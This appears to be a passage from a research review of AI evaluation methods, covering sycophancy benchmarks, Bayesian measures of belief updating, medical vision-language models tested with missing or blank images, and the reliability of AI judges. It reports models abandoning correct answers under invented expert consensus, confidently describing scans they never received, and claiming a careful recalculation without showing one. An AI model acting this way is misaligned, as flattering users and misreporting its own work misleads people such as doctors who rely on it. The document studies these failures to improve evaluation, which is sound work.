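A flip rate can also count a justified change of mind as a failure. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which a simulated user sends a model five messages, adapting to its replies. An AI judge then checks the conversation against rules that include resisting pressure and updating when the user gives valid evidence. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna to run 55 scenarios in which the user brings valid new evidence partway through, then scored the conversations with the flip-counting method of an earlier benchmark, SYCON Bench.

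That method recorded a flip in 25 of the 55 conversations. The FIGS judge passed 14 of these as correct updates and failed the other 11 for reasons unrelated to the flip. Of the 30 conversations without a flip, the judge failed 9 because the model had accommodated the user throughout. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SYCON Bench, which wasn't designed for conversations with new evidence, but it shows what would happen if someone used the benchmark on such conversations.

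Another benchmark, SycEval, counts any change from right to wrong or from wrong to right as sycophancy, though it also reports the two directions separately. When Pulipaka and colleagues repeated its procedure on 400 questions, the number of cases flagged depended heavily on which model graded the answers. On identical answers, GPT-4o flagged 93 cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40. Of the 40 cases Gemini flagged, 9 were valid corrections of wrong answers, and another 11 were correct answers that Gemini had misgraded.

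FIGS also provides some evidence against a general trade-off. An instruction to prioritize accuracy reduced the share of conversations with sycophancy in all eight models tested, by 24 to 57 percentage points, and no model broke the rule about updating on evidence, with or without the instruction. The lack of violations may partly reflect an easy test. In most of the conversations that GPT-5.6 Luna passed without a flip, its first answer was already right, so the new evidence didn't require a change. However, the instruction made the models more likely to ignore or misrepresent users' feelings.

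A model can be justified in changing its answer even when the user gives no evidence, because the user's doubt may prompt it to check its work. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked models to follow a counter through many rounds of arithmetic and say whether it would end above or below some value. When a user then disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies without a challenge and in 70% to 91% under four of six polite challenges, and 85% to 94% of the replies with working reached the correct answer. When a user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, the model was 51 percentage points more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one.

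Claude Haiku 4.5 was 16.5 percentage points more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one under the same challenge. When its reply showed no working, it changed its answer 98% of the time. In one case, it correctly said that the counter would end below 93.5 (the true value was 87). After the user disagreed, it announced a careful recalculation but showed none, and gave the value as 94.

A flip rate counts all of these changes alike, so Huang and Zhang ask evaluators to report the direction of flips wherever the right answer is known. They also ask for four other details.

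How models rank depends partly on the kind of challenge. Ten models' rankings when users stated an opposite opinion were almost unrelated to their rankings when users only disputed the answer, with an average correlation of −0.01. On moral questions, a fairly confident opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of switching by 38 percentage points, while a mild dispute raised it by only 5. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose by 3 points after the opinion and 15 after the dispute.

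Evaluators should also report the flip rate in a matched control, which replays the same conversation without the challenge. Some answers change anyway when the evaluator asks again. On the longest arithmetic problems, Haiku 4.5 changed about a quarter of its answers without any challenge. Huang and Zhang subtract this rate before attributing changes to the user.

When the models had to give their second answer as yes or no, pressure often pushed them towards "no" whatever the question, so an evaluator who words the question only one way can mistake this for a change of view. The effect of pressure also depends on how settled the model's answer was beforehand, which an evaluator can estimate by asking the question many times. On moral questions where a model's own answers were divided, a fairly confident opinion had an effect about 40 points larger than on questions it always answered the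 same way. A model can therefore look resistant because most of the test questions are ones it already answered the same way every time.

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) further separate the cases by whether the model's first answer was right and whether the user's opinion was right. They tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions. Larger models were less likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong opinion. In most model families, larger models were also more likely to accept a correct opinion after a wrong first answer. But when both the model and the user were wrong, larger models were no better at finding the right answer.

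This suggests that resistance and responsiveness can improve together as models grow. But the users offered only opinions, without evidence. A larger model may have accepted correct opinions because it recognized the right answer, so the study doesn't show how well larger models use evidence they couldn't have recalled themselves.

### How much an answer should change

Counting changed answers ignores changes in confidence. A good counterargument might justify lowering a model's confidence in an answer from 95% to 80%, which would leave the answer the same. A Bayesian measure compares the size of the model's change in confidence with the size that the evidence justifies.

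BASIL, which Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper of the same name, calculates the justified change from the model's own probabilities. The model states how likely an outcome *X* is before it sees some evidence *E*, and how likely that evidence would be if *X* were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of *X* after the evidence:

P\*(*X* | *E*) = P(*E* | *X*) P(*X*) / [P(*E* | *X*) P(*X*) + P(*E* | not *X*) (1 − P(*X*))]

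Suppose a model estimates a 40% chance that two companies will sign a deal. It also estimates that a friendly email between them would be 60% likely if they were going to sign and 20% likely if they weren't. After reading such an email, its estimate of a deal should rise to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.12), or 67%. If its estimate rises to 80%, it has updated too much.

To isolate the effect of the user, the researchers ask for the final probability using three prompts. The first contains only the evidence, the second adds that a named person believes *X*, and the third adds that the user believes *X*. They measure each shift in log odds, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], and treat the extra shift from the second prompt to the third as sycophancy.

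For GPT-4o-mini, the total shift was 0.398, but 0.323 of it, about four-fifths, appeared when a third party held the opinion. A comparison with and without the user's opinion would have counted the whole shift as sycophancy. The extra effect of the user was statistically significant in all six models reported, but its size varied greatly. It was 0.069 for Claude Haiku 4.5, enough to move an estimate of 50% to about 52%, and 1.163 for the smallest Llama model, enough to move it to about 76%.

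Atwell and colleagues retrained that small Llama model on its own most consistent answers. The extra effect of an opinion coming from the user rather than a third party fell from 1.163 to 0.120. But third-party opinions, which previously had almost no effect, now shifted the model's estimates by 0.657, so the total effect of a user's opinion fell only from 1.161 to 0.776.

The researchers also compare the final probabilities with the result of Bayes' rule. When a model had already updated too much and the user's opinion pushed it further in the same direction, its error increased. This was inevitable because the researchers selected cases that fit this description. When a model had updated too little, the user's opinion usually reduced its error by pushing the estimate towards the right value, so a sycophantic model can look more rational by accident.

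BASIL doesn't require an answer key, so researchers can use it on moral questions. But a model that answers 50% to everything passes both BASIL and the negation check. It passes BASIL because Bayes' rule also gives 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25), or 50%. The calculation also doesn't count the user's opinion as evidence, so a model that gives reasonable weight to a knowledgeable user's view can appear to make an error.

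A stricter standard is to compare models' judgments with experimental outcomes. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models real results from three areas of biology, such as measurements of how drugs affect genes in cancer cells. The models saw up to 16 results one at a time and estimated after each one how likely a related hypothesis was. The researchers withheld the experiment that directly tested the hypothesis and used it to determine whether the hypothesis was supported.

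For each new result, they measured the change in the model's log odds, called the weight of evidence:

*w* = 10 log₁₀[*p*ₖ/(1 − *p*ₖ)] − 10 log₁₀[*p*ₖ₋₁/(1 − *p*ₖ₋₁)]

where *p*ₖ is the model's estimate after *k* results. They then compared these changes with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported, and summarized the relationship with a slope, β. If β is 1, the changes are the right size on average. If β is below 1, they are too large.

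On average, every model became more confident after supporting results and less confident after contrary ones, and moved little after inconclusive ones. But the changes were too large. The slope ranged from 0.13, for an open Qwen3 model answering without reasoning, to 0.89, for a version the researchers had trained for the task, with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in between. With a slope of 0.13, when a model moves from 50% to 80%, the outcomes justify a move to only about 54%.

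The trained version, Ibis0, was the only one whose margin of error included a slope of 1. Its training reward was 1 − (*p* − θ)², where *p* is the stated probability and θ is 1 for a supported hypothesis and 0 otherwise. Half of the hypotheses were supported, so a model that always answered 50% would receive 0.75 every time and could do better only by distinguishing supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. A constant answer can maximize the majority-vote reward but not this one.

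A model could forecast accurately and still change its forecasts by the wrong amount. Another version of Ibis0, which output a probability directly instead of writing it as text, made the most accurate forecasts but had a slope of only 0.41. Models also gave the most weight to different results than biologists did. In the drug experiments, for instance, Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects across all genes than to specific measurements that bore more directly on the hypothesis.

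Opus 5 also accepted only 27% of the suggestions from credible sources in Shapira and colleagues' experiment, yet it reacted too strongly to the experimental results in biology. One likely reason is that the sources only made an assertion about an exam question the model already had an answer to, whereas the biology results were data about a hypothesis whose truth it had to estimate. How a model responds to an expert's word is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to data, and the two need separate tests.

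## Medical diagnoses that stay the same without the image

Another way to test whether a model uses a piece of evidence is to remove it and ask the question again. For a question about a medical image, the evaluator deletes the image or replaces it with a blank one and keeps everything else the same. The model's score without the image is the no-evidence baseline. If it is close to the normal score, either the model ignores the image or the image adds little to what the text already reveals.

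### How partial-input tests developed

Researchers have long tested models on only part of the input. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis did much better than always choosing the most common label, as Brown, Yang and colleagues recount in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), even though a hypothesis such as "The man is asleep" should be impossible to classify without its premise. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the answer in their wording.

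Questions about pictures had the same weakness. On one early benchmark, Visual7W, models given only the question and the candidate answers were competitive with models that also saw the picture. Benchmark designers later used this test to filter questions. MMStar excludes those that language models could answer without the picture, and the first step in building MMMU-Pro was to remove such questions from an older benchmark, MMMU.

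A model can answer correctly without the picture by using general knowledge of the subject or patterns it has learned from the benchmark. To separate these causes, Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on four-fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this with a different fifth each time until they had tested every question. On MMMU, this training barely changed the score, so GPT-4o, which answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images, probably relies on general knowledge. VSI-Bench asks about the layout of rooms in videos, and more than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". Training raised the text-only score on that benchmark by 17.9 percentage points.

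A low no-evidence baseline can be misleading. Before training, the text-only model scored about 25% on MMStar and on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench, where a model could learn much more from the text.

### What a high baseline implies

High accuracy without images doesn't prove that a model ignores images when it has them. Suppose that 80% of patients with a certain history have a clot in the lung, and that a scan gives the right result for 95% of patients, with or without a clot. A doctor who always follows the scan is right 95% of the time. Without scans, she does best by diagnosing a clot in everyone, and she is right 80% of the time. She keeps 84% of her accuracy (80/95) without scans, even though she follows every scan she is given. Her diagnosis is also the same with and without the scan for the 77% of patients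 whose scan shows a clot.

The gain from the evidence is more informative, because it is 15 points for this doctor and zero for a model that diagnoses a clot in everyone. Removing the scan is also not a relevant change as defined earlier, because it only makes the correct answer less certain and doesn't change it to "no clot".

In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured how much of their accuracy four frontier models from 2025 kept without images. The models kept 70 to 80% on average across six benchmarks, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. These shares include lucky guesses, which matter most on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, because the researchers used only yes-or-no questions there. The share also varied more than the averages suggest. The paper's counts imply that on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions with five options each, Gemini 2.5 Pro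 scored 49% without images and 66% with them, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% without and 78% with. Gemini 3 Pro, the more accurate model with images, gained far more from them.

Asadi and colleagues asked AI models 200 questions about images they had not supplied, and on average the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent scans, heart tracings and skin photographs, its common answers included heart attack and melanoma. If an image failed to upload in a hospital, a model could return such a diagnosis without warning that the image was missing.

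The baseline also depends on how the evaluator asks. GPT-5.1 scored lower when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Evaluators who ask for a guess may therefore underestimate how much a model can answer from the text.

The most extreme result came from a small text-only model that the researchers trained on roughly 573,000 chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists could see the X-rays but had no chance to learn the benchmark's patterns.

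Newer models also gain from images, but the gain varies widely. In *OMNIVCBENCH*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 300 questions about figures from cell-biology papers. It scored 57.3% with the figures and 34.7% without them. Guessing among the six options would score 16.7%. Two open models scored no lower without the figures. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions from Polish specialist exams, and the best model scored 79.0%. The models got more useful information from the question text than from the image and did worse on questions that depended mainly on the image.

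*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a much smaller gain from images on MedXpertQA-MM than Asadi and colleagues found on the same medical benchmark. The study tested five models on 4,751 questions with and without images. Adding the images raised accuracy by 77.3 points on scanned documents but by only 1.2 on MedXpertQA-MM. The test settings may explain part of the difference between the two studies. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* limited most replies to 128 tokens, and GPT-5.5 often returned nothing, while Asadi and colleagues let their models reason at length.

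### Challenging a diagnosis made from a blank image

Outside a benchmark, a doctor who reads a model's diagnosis has no baseline to compare it with. *Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questioning the diagnosis could help. If a model gives up its answer more easily when it was not given the image, asking "Are you sure?" would expose a diagnosis made without it.

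The researchers used 60 questions from the Italian state examination for physicians, each with five options and an image such as a CT scan or an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The model, which they don't name, received either the real image or a white rectangle of the same size. Its instructions allowed it to decline to answer if the image was missing. In earlier work, the researchers had asked the model each question ten times in each condition. It answered 38 questions correctly every time in both conditions, and four correctly with the image but not without it. It got seven wrong in both conditions and gave varying answers to the other 11.

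The researchers then challenged each answer over ten rounds. In one version, they asked the model whether it was sure and told it to reconsider carefully. In the other, they falsely claimed that three independent specialists had reviewed the case and agreed on a specific different answer. The table shows the flip rate after the first challenge, for questions the model had answered in both conditions.

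| Challenge | Questions | Flip rate with the real image | Flip rate with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare doubt | 56 | 62.5% | 51.8% |
| Invented expert consensus | 54 | 94.4% | 98.1% |

Under bare doubt, the model changed its answers slightly less often when it had seen only a blank, whereas a useful warning sign would require it to change them more often. The difference is uncertain because it comes from only ten questions, eight where the answer changed only with the real image and two where it changed only with the blank. Under the consensus challenge, the model changed nearly all its answers, so any difference between the image and the blank would have been small. A second model from another company changed far fewer answers under the same challenge, and its rates were also close, at 34.2% with the image and 36.8% without it on the 38 questions.

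The rates may also be similar because the model ignored the image even when it had one, since it could answer the 38 questions from the text alone. In that case, both sets of answers were based on the same text. Only the four questions that required the image avoid this problem. The model abandoned its correct answers to all four at the first challenge of either kind. On one, it correctly read an ECG as showing damage to the front wall of the heart and explained why the back wall was not affected. After the invented consensus, it reinterpreted the same ECG to support damage to the back wall. Four questions are too few to tell whether the model generally abandons image-based answers this easily.

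Expressing doubt without giving a reason also kept the model switching answers, an average of 7.4 times in ten rounds, compared with 1.9 times under the invented consensus. When the researchers replaced the ECG with a blank, the model first replied that it could see no tracing, then described one after a single "Are you sure?" Two rounds later, it replied that it had perhaps seen something that wasn't there and chose yet another answer.

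The model noted at the start that the image was blank on 35 of the 60 questions, but still answered 29 of those. It declined the other six at first, then gave a diagnosis under pressure. Felizzi and colleagues conclude that neither the model's comments nor its stability shows whether a diagnosis was based on the image. This seems too harsh on the comments, since they would warn a doctor who read them. But the model gave no warning on the other 25 questions, and software that extracts only the chosen option would discard any warning.

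The researchers tested only two of the six levels of pressure in the scheme they adapted, and did not decide in advance how large a difference would matter. Under the invented consensus, the results rule out blank-image answers being more fragile by over about 10 points, but they don't rule out a smaller gap. Neither challenge made a claim about the image that the model could check. An example of such a claim would be a user falsely saying that an ECG showed a particular abnormality. A model that used the image could reject that claim only when it had the real tracing.

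### Similar accuracy, different reactions to a black image

Accuracy with the image also poorly predicts what a model does without it. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) tested nine open models on 1,000 questions about everyday photographs, then replaced each photograph with a black rectangle. A reply counts as a shortcut if the model invents an answer instead of declining or pointing out that the image is blank. The test was repeated with random noise and with an unrelated photograph. With the unrelated photograph, a shortcut means asserting that an object mentioned in the question is present when it isn't. The table shows four of the models.

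| Model | Accuracy with the right photograph | Shortcuts with a black image | Shortcuts with noise | Shortcuts with an unrelated photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | 71.3% | 99.4% | 79.1% | 37.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 66.9% | 91.0% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 68.1% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.8% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 14.3% |

Molmo2 and LLaVA-NeXT differ by about three points in accuracy and by 85 points in how often they invent an answer about a black image. Hong and Quan infer that LLaVA-NeXT uses the image. The last column gives a reason to doubt this, because both models asserted absent objects at almost the same rate when shown an unrelated photograph. A model can decline a question about a black image just by noticing that there is no picture, without being able to use what a real picture shows.

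A model's shortcut rate can rise sharply while its accuracy barely changes. In a failed attempt at training, Hong and Quan taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer its replies to real photographs over its replies to black images. Its accuracy fell by one point, while its shortcut rate with black images rose from 45.8% to 99.7%.

Real images are more often poor than missing. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, added noise or blur to medical images in 14 steps, ending with a black image. They followed cases that MedGemma, a medical model from Google, had answered correctly and confidently from the clean image. For each dataset and type of damage, they found the step at which the model was confidently right no more often than if it had always given the most common answer. At that step, it still answered instead of choosing "I don't know" in 16% to 100% of cases.

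Hao and Floresca note that a blurred image can still contain some information, so they don't treat every unchanged diagnosis as proof that the model ignored the image. They also criticize earlier work for counting matching answers with and without the image as failures, since answers can match by chance or because the text suggests the right one.

### Shortcuts in the questions and images

*MedQA-MM*, an audit of medical exam questions by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), shows where models can get their answers when they don't need the image. The researchers collected 7,706 questions from six medical datasets and tested open models in 13 configurations, leaving out different parts of each question.

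| What the model receives | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

Removing the image lowered the models' accuracy by 8.7 points, while removing the question text lowered it by 18.8. To find out which clues the models used, Wang and colleagues edited the options without changing the correct answer. In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and removing this difference lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points when they reworded wrong options that contained giveaways such as "always" or "never", and by 4.8 points when they edited the options so that the correct one was no longer the only one to mention a location or direction.

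In the length test, models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong ones 2.9 points less often. This shift towards the reworded options suggests that the edits did not lower accuracy simply by making the questions harder, though they may also have made those options more plausible.

Images contain shortcuts too, so a model can score higher with the image without recognizing the disease. Some images have arrows or circles that point to the answer. When the researchers erased such marks from 200 images, GPT-5.4 mini lost 3.6 points, although other models that mentioned the marks lost little. Whether a clue is a shortcut depends on the question. A chest tube may be the subject of the question, or it may reveal that a doctor has already treated the disease the model is supposed to find.

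Wang and colleagues then filtered and repaired the questions to produce a set of 1,000, also called MedQA-MM, on which models score 5.2% without the image. Most of these questions appear to have five options, so guessing would score about 20%. A score this far below chance means the text still influences the answers but leads models to wrong ones, probably because the filter kept questions that models had failed without the image. With the image, the models reached only 26.6%. The researchers also examined 70 errors and attributed 29 to faults in the questions or data, so part of the difficulty does not come from reading images.

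Asadi and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed every question that any of three models could answer without the image. GPT-5.1's accuracy on a five-option microscopy benchmark fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Evaluators can use such filtered sets to compare models, but the scores do not estimate how well the models read images in general.

### Answers inferred from the remaining text

A model that answers correctly without the evidence may have used knowledge or sound reasoning. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) defend this possibility in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. They gave 12 models the answer options from text-only exams without the questions, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

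The researchers read 180 of the written explanations that three models produced before answering. In some, the model used a superficial clue, such as picking 1.5 because it was the only number containing a 5. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or tried to work out what the question had been. When they tried to reconstruct a question on ARC, their version matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if they then answered correctly and 9% of the time if they answered incorrectly. On MMLU, a set of college-level questions, the figures were 77% and 13%.

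*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two kinds of reasoning from the options alone lead to the same answer. The options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model can choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. The paper's auditing tool counts a question as having a shortcut only if models answer it correctly from the options and the question they reconstruct doesn't match the real one.

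The written explanations are imperfect evidence because a model may not describe how it reached its answer. They passed three checks, including one in which another model predicted the chosen option from the explanation more than 90% of the time, but Balepur and colleagues treat them as only suggestive. A model might also have reconstructed a question because it saw it in training, although none of the reconstructions copied the original word for word.

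Changing an answer option can reveal a shortcut without relying on the model's explanation. In one question, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to pick what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. It chose the car engine from the options alone because the others, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, seemed to belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the new correct answer, the model picked the glass bottle.

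Working out what a scan probably shows from a patient's history is a real clinical skill, but this defends the models better than it defends the benchmarks. If people read a benchmark score as a measure of how well a model interprets scans, correct inferences from the history inflate it as much as lucky guesses do.

### When an unchanged answer is legitimate

A model can reasonably give the same answer without the image if the remaining information still makes that answer the best one. In the earlier example, a clot is the best diagnosis whether the scan shows one or is missing, but the model's confidence should be about 99% with the positive scan and 80% without a scan. A model can also reasonably guess when an exam doesn't let it decline to answer. Some questions can be answered without the image because it only illustrates what the text already states.

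A model still should not describe a finding in an image it never received, or keep a diagnosis after the image has changed to contradict it. Evaluators can expose invented findings by removing the image, but they have to supply a different image to learn whether the model would keep a contradicted diagnosis.

*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested nine frontier models, including Gemini 4 Argon, on 507 cases and erased the lesion that each question asked about. The models were 83% to 89% accurate on questions that were answerable from the images. After the lesion was erased, they still reported it in 41% to 62% of the images, with Gemini 4 Argon doing so least often. MedScope-4B, a much smaller model, was about as accurate as the frontier models on the answerable questions but scored 29 to 49 points higher on the study's measure of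 sensitivity to the erased evidence.

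## AI judges that miss changes in what they judge

Developers use AI judges to score answers on benchmarks, screen content and supply the reward for training other models. An evaluator gives the judge some material and a grading rule, and the judge returns a grade or picks the better of two answers. The evidence is whatever should decide the grade under that rule. For example, a judge that checks whether a scientific claim goes beyond its data should change its verdict when someone exaggerates the claim. The usual checks on judges don't include such changes.

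### The usual checks

Evaluators commonly test an AI judge by asking for the same verdict several times, comparing its verdicts with people's, swapping the order of the answers, and checking whether it prefers longer answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) used these checks to audit 21 models from nine providers, collecting about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. MT-Bench records which of two chatbot answers people preferred, JudgeBench records which of two answers is objectively correct, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

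On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people in 79% to 85% of comparisons. Some of this agreement is luck, which Cohen's kappa is meant to remove:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the people gave verdicts in the same proportions but independently. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and verdicts unrelated to people's give 0. On MT-Bench, every judge's κ, multiplied by 100, was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its raw agreement. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

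Chance explains less than half of the gap between raw agreement and κ on MT-Bench, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a κ of 0.511. With two equally common verdicts, *p*ₑ is 0.5 and κ should be (0.849 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.70. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie, while κ apparently includes them and so also counts a judge's failures to recognize ties.

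Agreement with people's preferences was also a poor guide to whether a judge could recognize a correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Answer length mattered little, at least under the one set of grading instructions the researchers used. The correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between answers was below 0.011 for every model.

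### A judge that always picks the first answer

Suppose a judge always prefers whichever answer comes first. The table shows how it would do on 100 pairs in which one answer is better.

| Check | Better answer always comes first | Better answer comes first in half the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict when repeated | 100% | 100% |
| Raw agreement with the labels | 100% | 50% |
| κ | Undefined | 0 |
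| Prefers the same answer after a swap | 0% | 0% |

The case in the first column can occur in practice. Norman and colleagues report that the standard way of loading RewardBench for this type of judge puts every chosen answer first, so this judge would agree with every label. Using κ doesn't solve the problem, because when every label is the same, any judge that sometimes gives the other verdict has a κ of zero, even if it is 99% accurate. The researchers therefore randomized the answers' positions before measuring agreement.

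Two real judges gave highly repeatable verdicts but strongly favored one position. Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, the highest in the audit, but swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs. Its position bias, the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that favor the first answer, was 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeat reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. No other judge had both a repeat reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10.

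The swap results are better evidence than the bias scores. If a judge never calls a tie, its position bias can be at most half the share of verdicts that change after a swap. For Qwen, that limit would be about 0.09. The reported bias is twice that, so ties or some other difference in counting must have affected it.

Swapping the answers is still an irrelevant change, so a judge that calls every pair a tie passes both the repeat test and the swap test. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) therefore built two kinds of pair from the same 102 benchmark items. One kind contained two copies of the same answer, which a judge should call a tie. The other contained the benchmark's preferred answer and a rejected answer of similar length.

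Two Qwen models called every identical pair a tie with both neutral and strict instructions. In the other pairs, they picked the preferred answer 82% and 87% of the time with neutral instructions, but 59% and 79% with strict ones, counting ties as misses. The test with identical pairs could not have revealed this drop.

A good average can also hide a weakness. In a later test of 485 items, another model met the researchers' standards on both kinds of pair. But when given strict instructions, it picked the preferred answer in only 58 of the 154 items about following precise instructions.

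Identical copies are also unusually easy to recognize. Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 identical pairs that contained text. But when Usami and colleagues gave it 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words, it chose the answer in the same position before and after the two were swapped for 58 of the pairs.

### Small edits that should change the verdict

To measure S and R separately, Chen and colleagues asked seven judges to grade whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. One AI model edited the claims, and a model from a different family checked that the facts had stayed the same. Three people then compared each pair of sentences, without knowing which was the original, and decided whether either one claimed more than the evidence allowed. Because people made this decision, a blind spot shared by several models could not affect which edits counted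 as relevant.

The people labeled 478 pairs and agreed with one another 85% of the time. After the researchers removed edits that had not worked as intended, 246 relevant edits and 96 irrelevant ones remained. The average S of 0.945 and R of 0.319 given earlier come from these edits. The judges changed their verdict about six times as often after relevant edits as after irrelevant ones, so the claims did affect their verdicts, but they missed about two-thirds of the exaggerations.

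R ranged from 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout. When asked to grade the same item again, Llama 4 Scout gave the same grade 97% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 41% of the time, so choosing between them by repeatability would have favored the worse judge. Haiku's S was still 0.917, so its changes in grade must rarely have crossed the cut-off.

Irrelevant edits were hard to write. The editing model lengthened sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim about what people know. Chen and colleagues fixed this by automatically rejecting edits with such phrases, but their annotators still disagreed about added descriptions. One annotator thought that changing "aerosols" to "aerosols, the artificially designed particles" altered the claim, while the other two almost never thought that edits of this kind did.

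The researchers dropped both kinds of edit that added length, so the S of 0.945 covers only changes to formatting, formality and clause order. Earlier studies found that length can sway judges, so S might have been lower if the test had included those edits.

### Wider claims and more certain claims

Chen and colleagues distinguish exaggerating a claim's scope, meaning the range of cases it covers, from exaggerating its certainty. In the sentence "The method may improve flood forecasts in this river basin," changing "this river basin" to "all river basins" widens the scope. Changing "may improve" to "improves" strengthens only the certainty.

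The judges detected wider scope more often than greater certainty, with an average R of 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for certainty. R was higher for scope with all seven judges, though for one the difference was only 0.003. The results vary more when broken down by kind of edit.

| Edit | Type | R |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 0.445 |
| Extend the claim to a neighboring field | Scope | 0.445 |
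| Turn one observation into a general rule | Scope | 0.358 |
| Widen the population | Scope | 0.299 |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | Certainty | 0.379 |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | Certainty | 0.235 |
| Remove a hedge ("may") | Certainty | 0.210 |

The two groups overlap, because judges noticed missing conditions more often than two of the four scope edits. The researchers found that grouping the edits by the kind of wording that changed explained the variation slightly better. They had predicted a difference of 0.33 between the original groups and said they would reject their hypothesis if it was below 0.10. The measured difference was 0.121, with a 95% interval from 0.052 to 0.189. There is good evidence that these judges notice some exaggerations more easily than others, but weaker evidence that scope and certainty are the right way to divide them.

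Chen and colleagues also write in their abstract that telling a model to be accurate affects scope and certainty in opposite directions. This is a prediction, not something they measured. They offer it to explain an earlier study in which models overgeneralized more in their summaries when asked to be accurate.

The low R does not show that AI judges miss most differences in quality. Removing "may" from a sentence is a small exaggeration, and a judge might lower its grade slightly without crossing the cut-off. The best judges in Norman and colleagues' audit did well at a different task, telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with a κ of up to 0.875 on JudgeBench. The seven judges were also mostly small, cheap models. The researchers report using four domains but don't name them, and all their edits concern only whether a claim goes too far.

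People may also have had an easier task, because they saw both versions side by side, while the judges appear to have graded each sentence separately. This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since the model that checked the edits also saw both versions and detected that the claim was stronger in only 24% of scope edits and 9% of certainty edits. But people had not yet confirmed these edits, so some may not have changed the claim.

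### Labels that surface form can predict

Comparing judges with human labels might not have revealed these failures, because simple features of the text can predict many of the labels. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to guess which of two answers a benchmark's label favored. They gave the classifiers only features of the answers, such as length, punctuation and short character strings, and left out the question and any evidence. They tested the classifiers on items outside the training data.

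The best classifier was right on 67.4% of pairs in MT-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and its successor, and 54.7% in RM-Bench. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers report a range of 55% to 67% for five public sets, but that range comes from these four. The fifth, HelpSteer2, rates answers one at a time, so it has no comparable figure.

The judges in Norman and colleagues' audit agreed with 79% to 85% of MT-Bench labels, so the classifier achieved at least half of their advantage over guessing. This doesn't show that the judges relied on the same features. The classifier learned from the benchmark's own labels, and short strings of characters can capture some content as well as style. People may also have preferred longer answers on MT-Bench because they were more complete, so length may partly reflect quality. A judge's agreement score should still be reported with this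 baseline, for the same reason that accuracy on medical images should be reported with a score obtained without the image.

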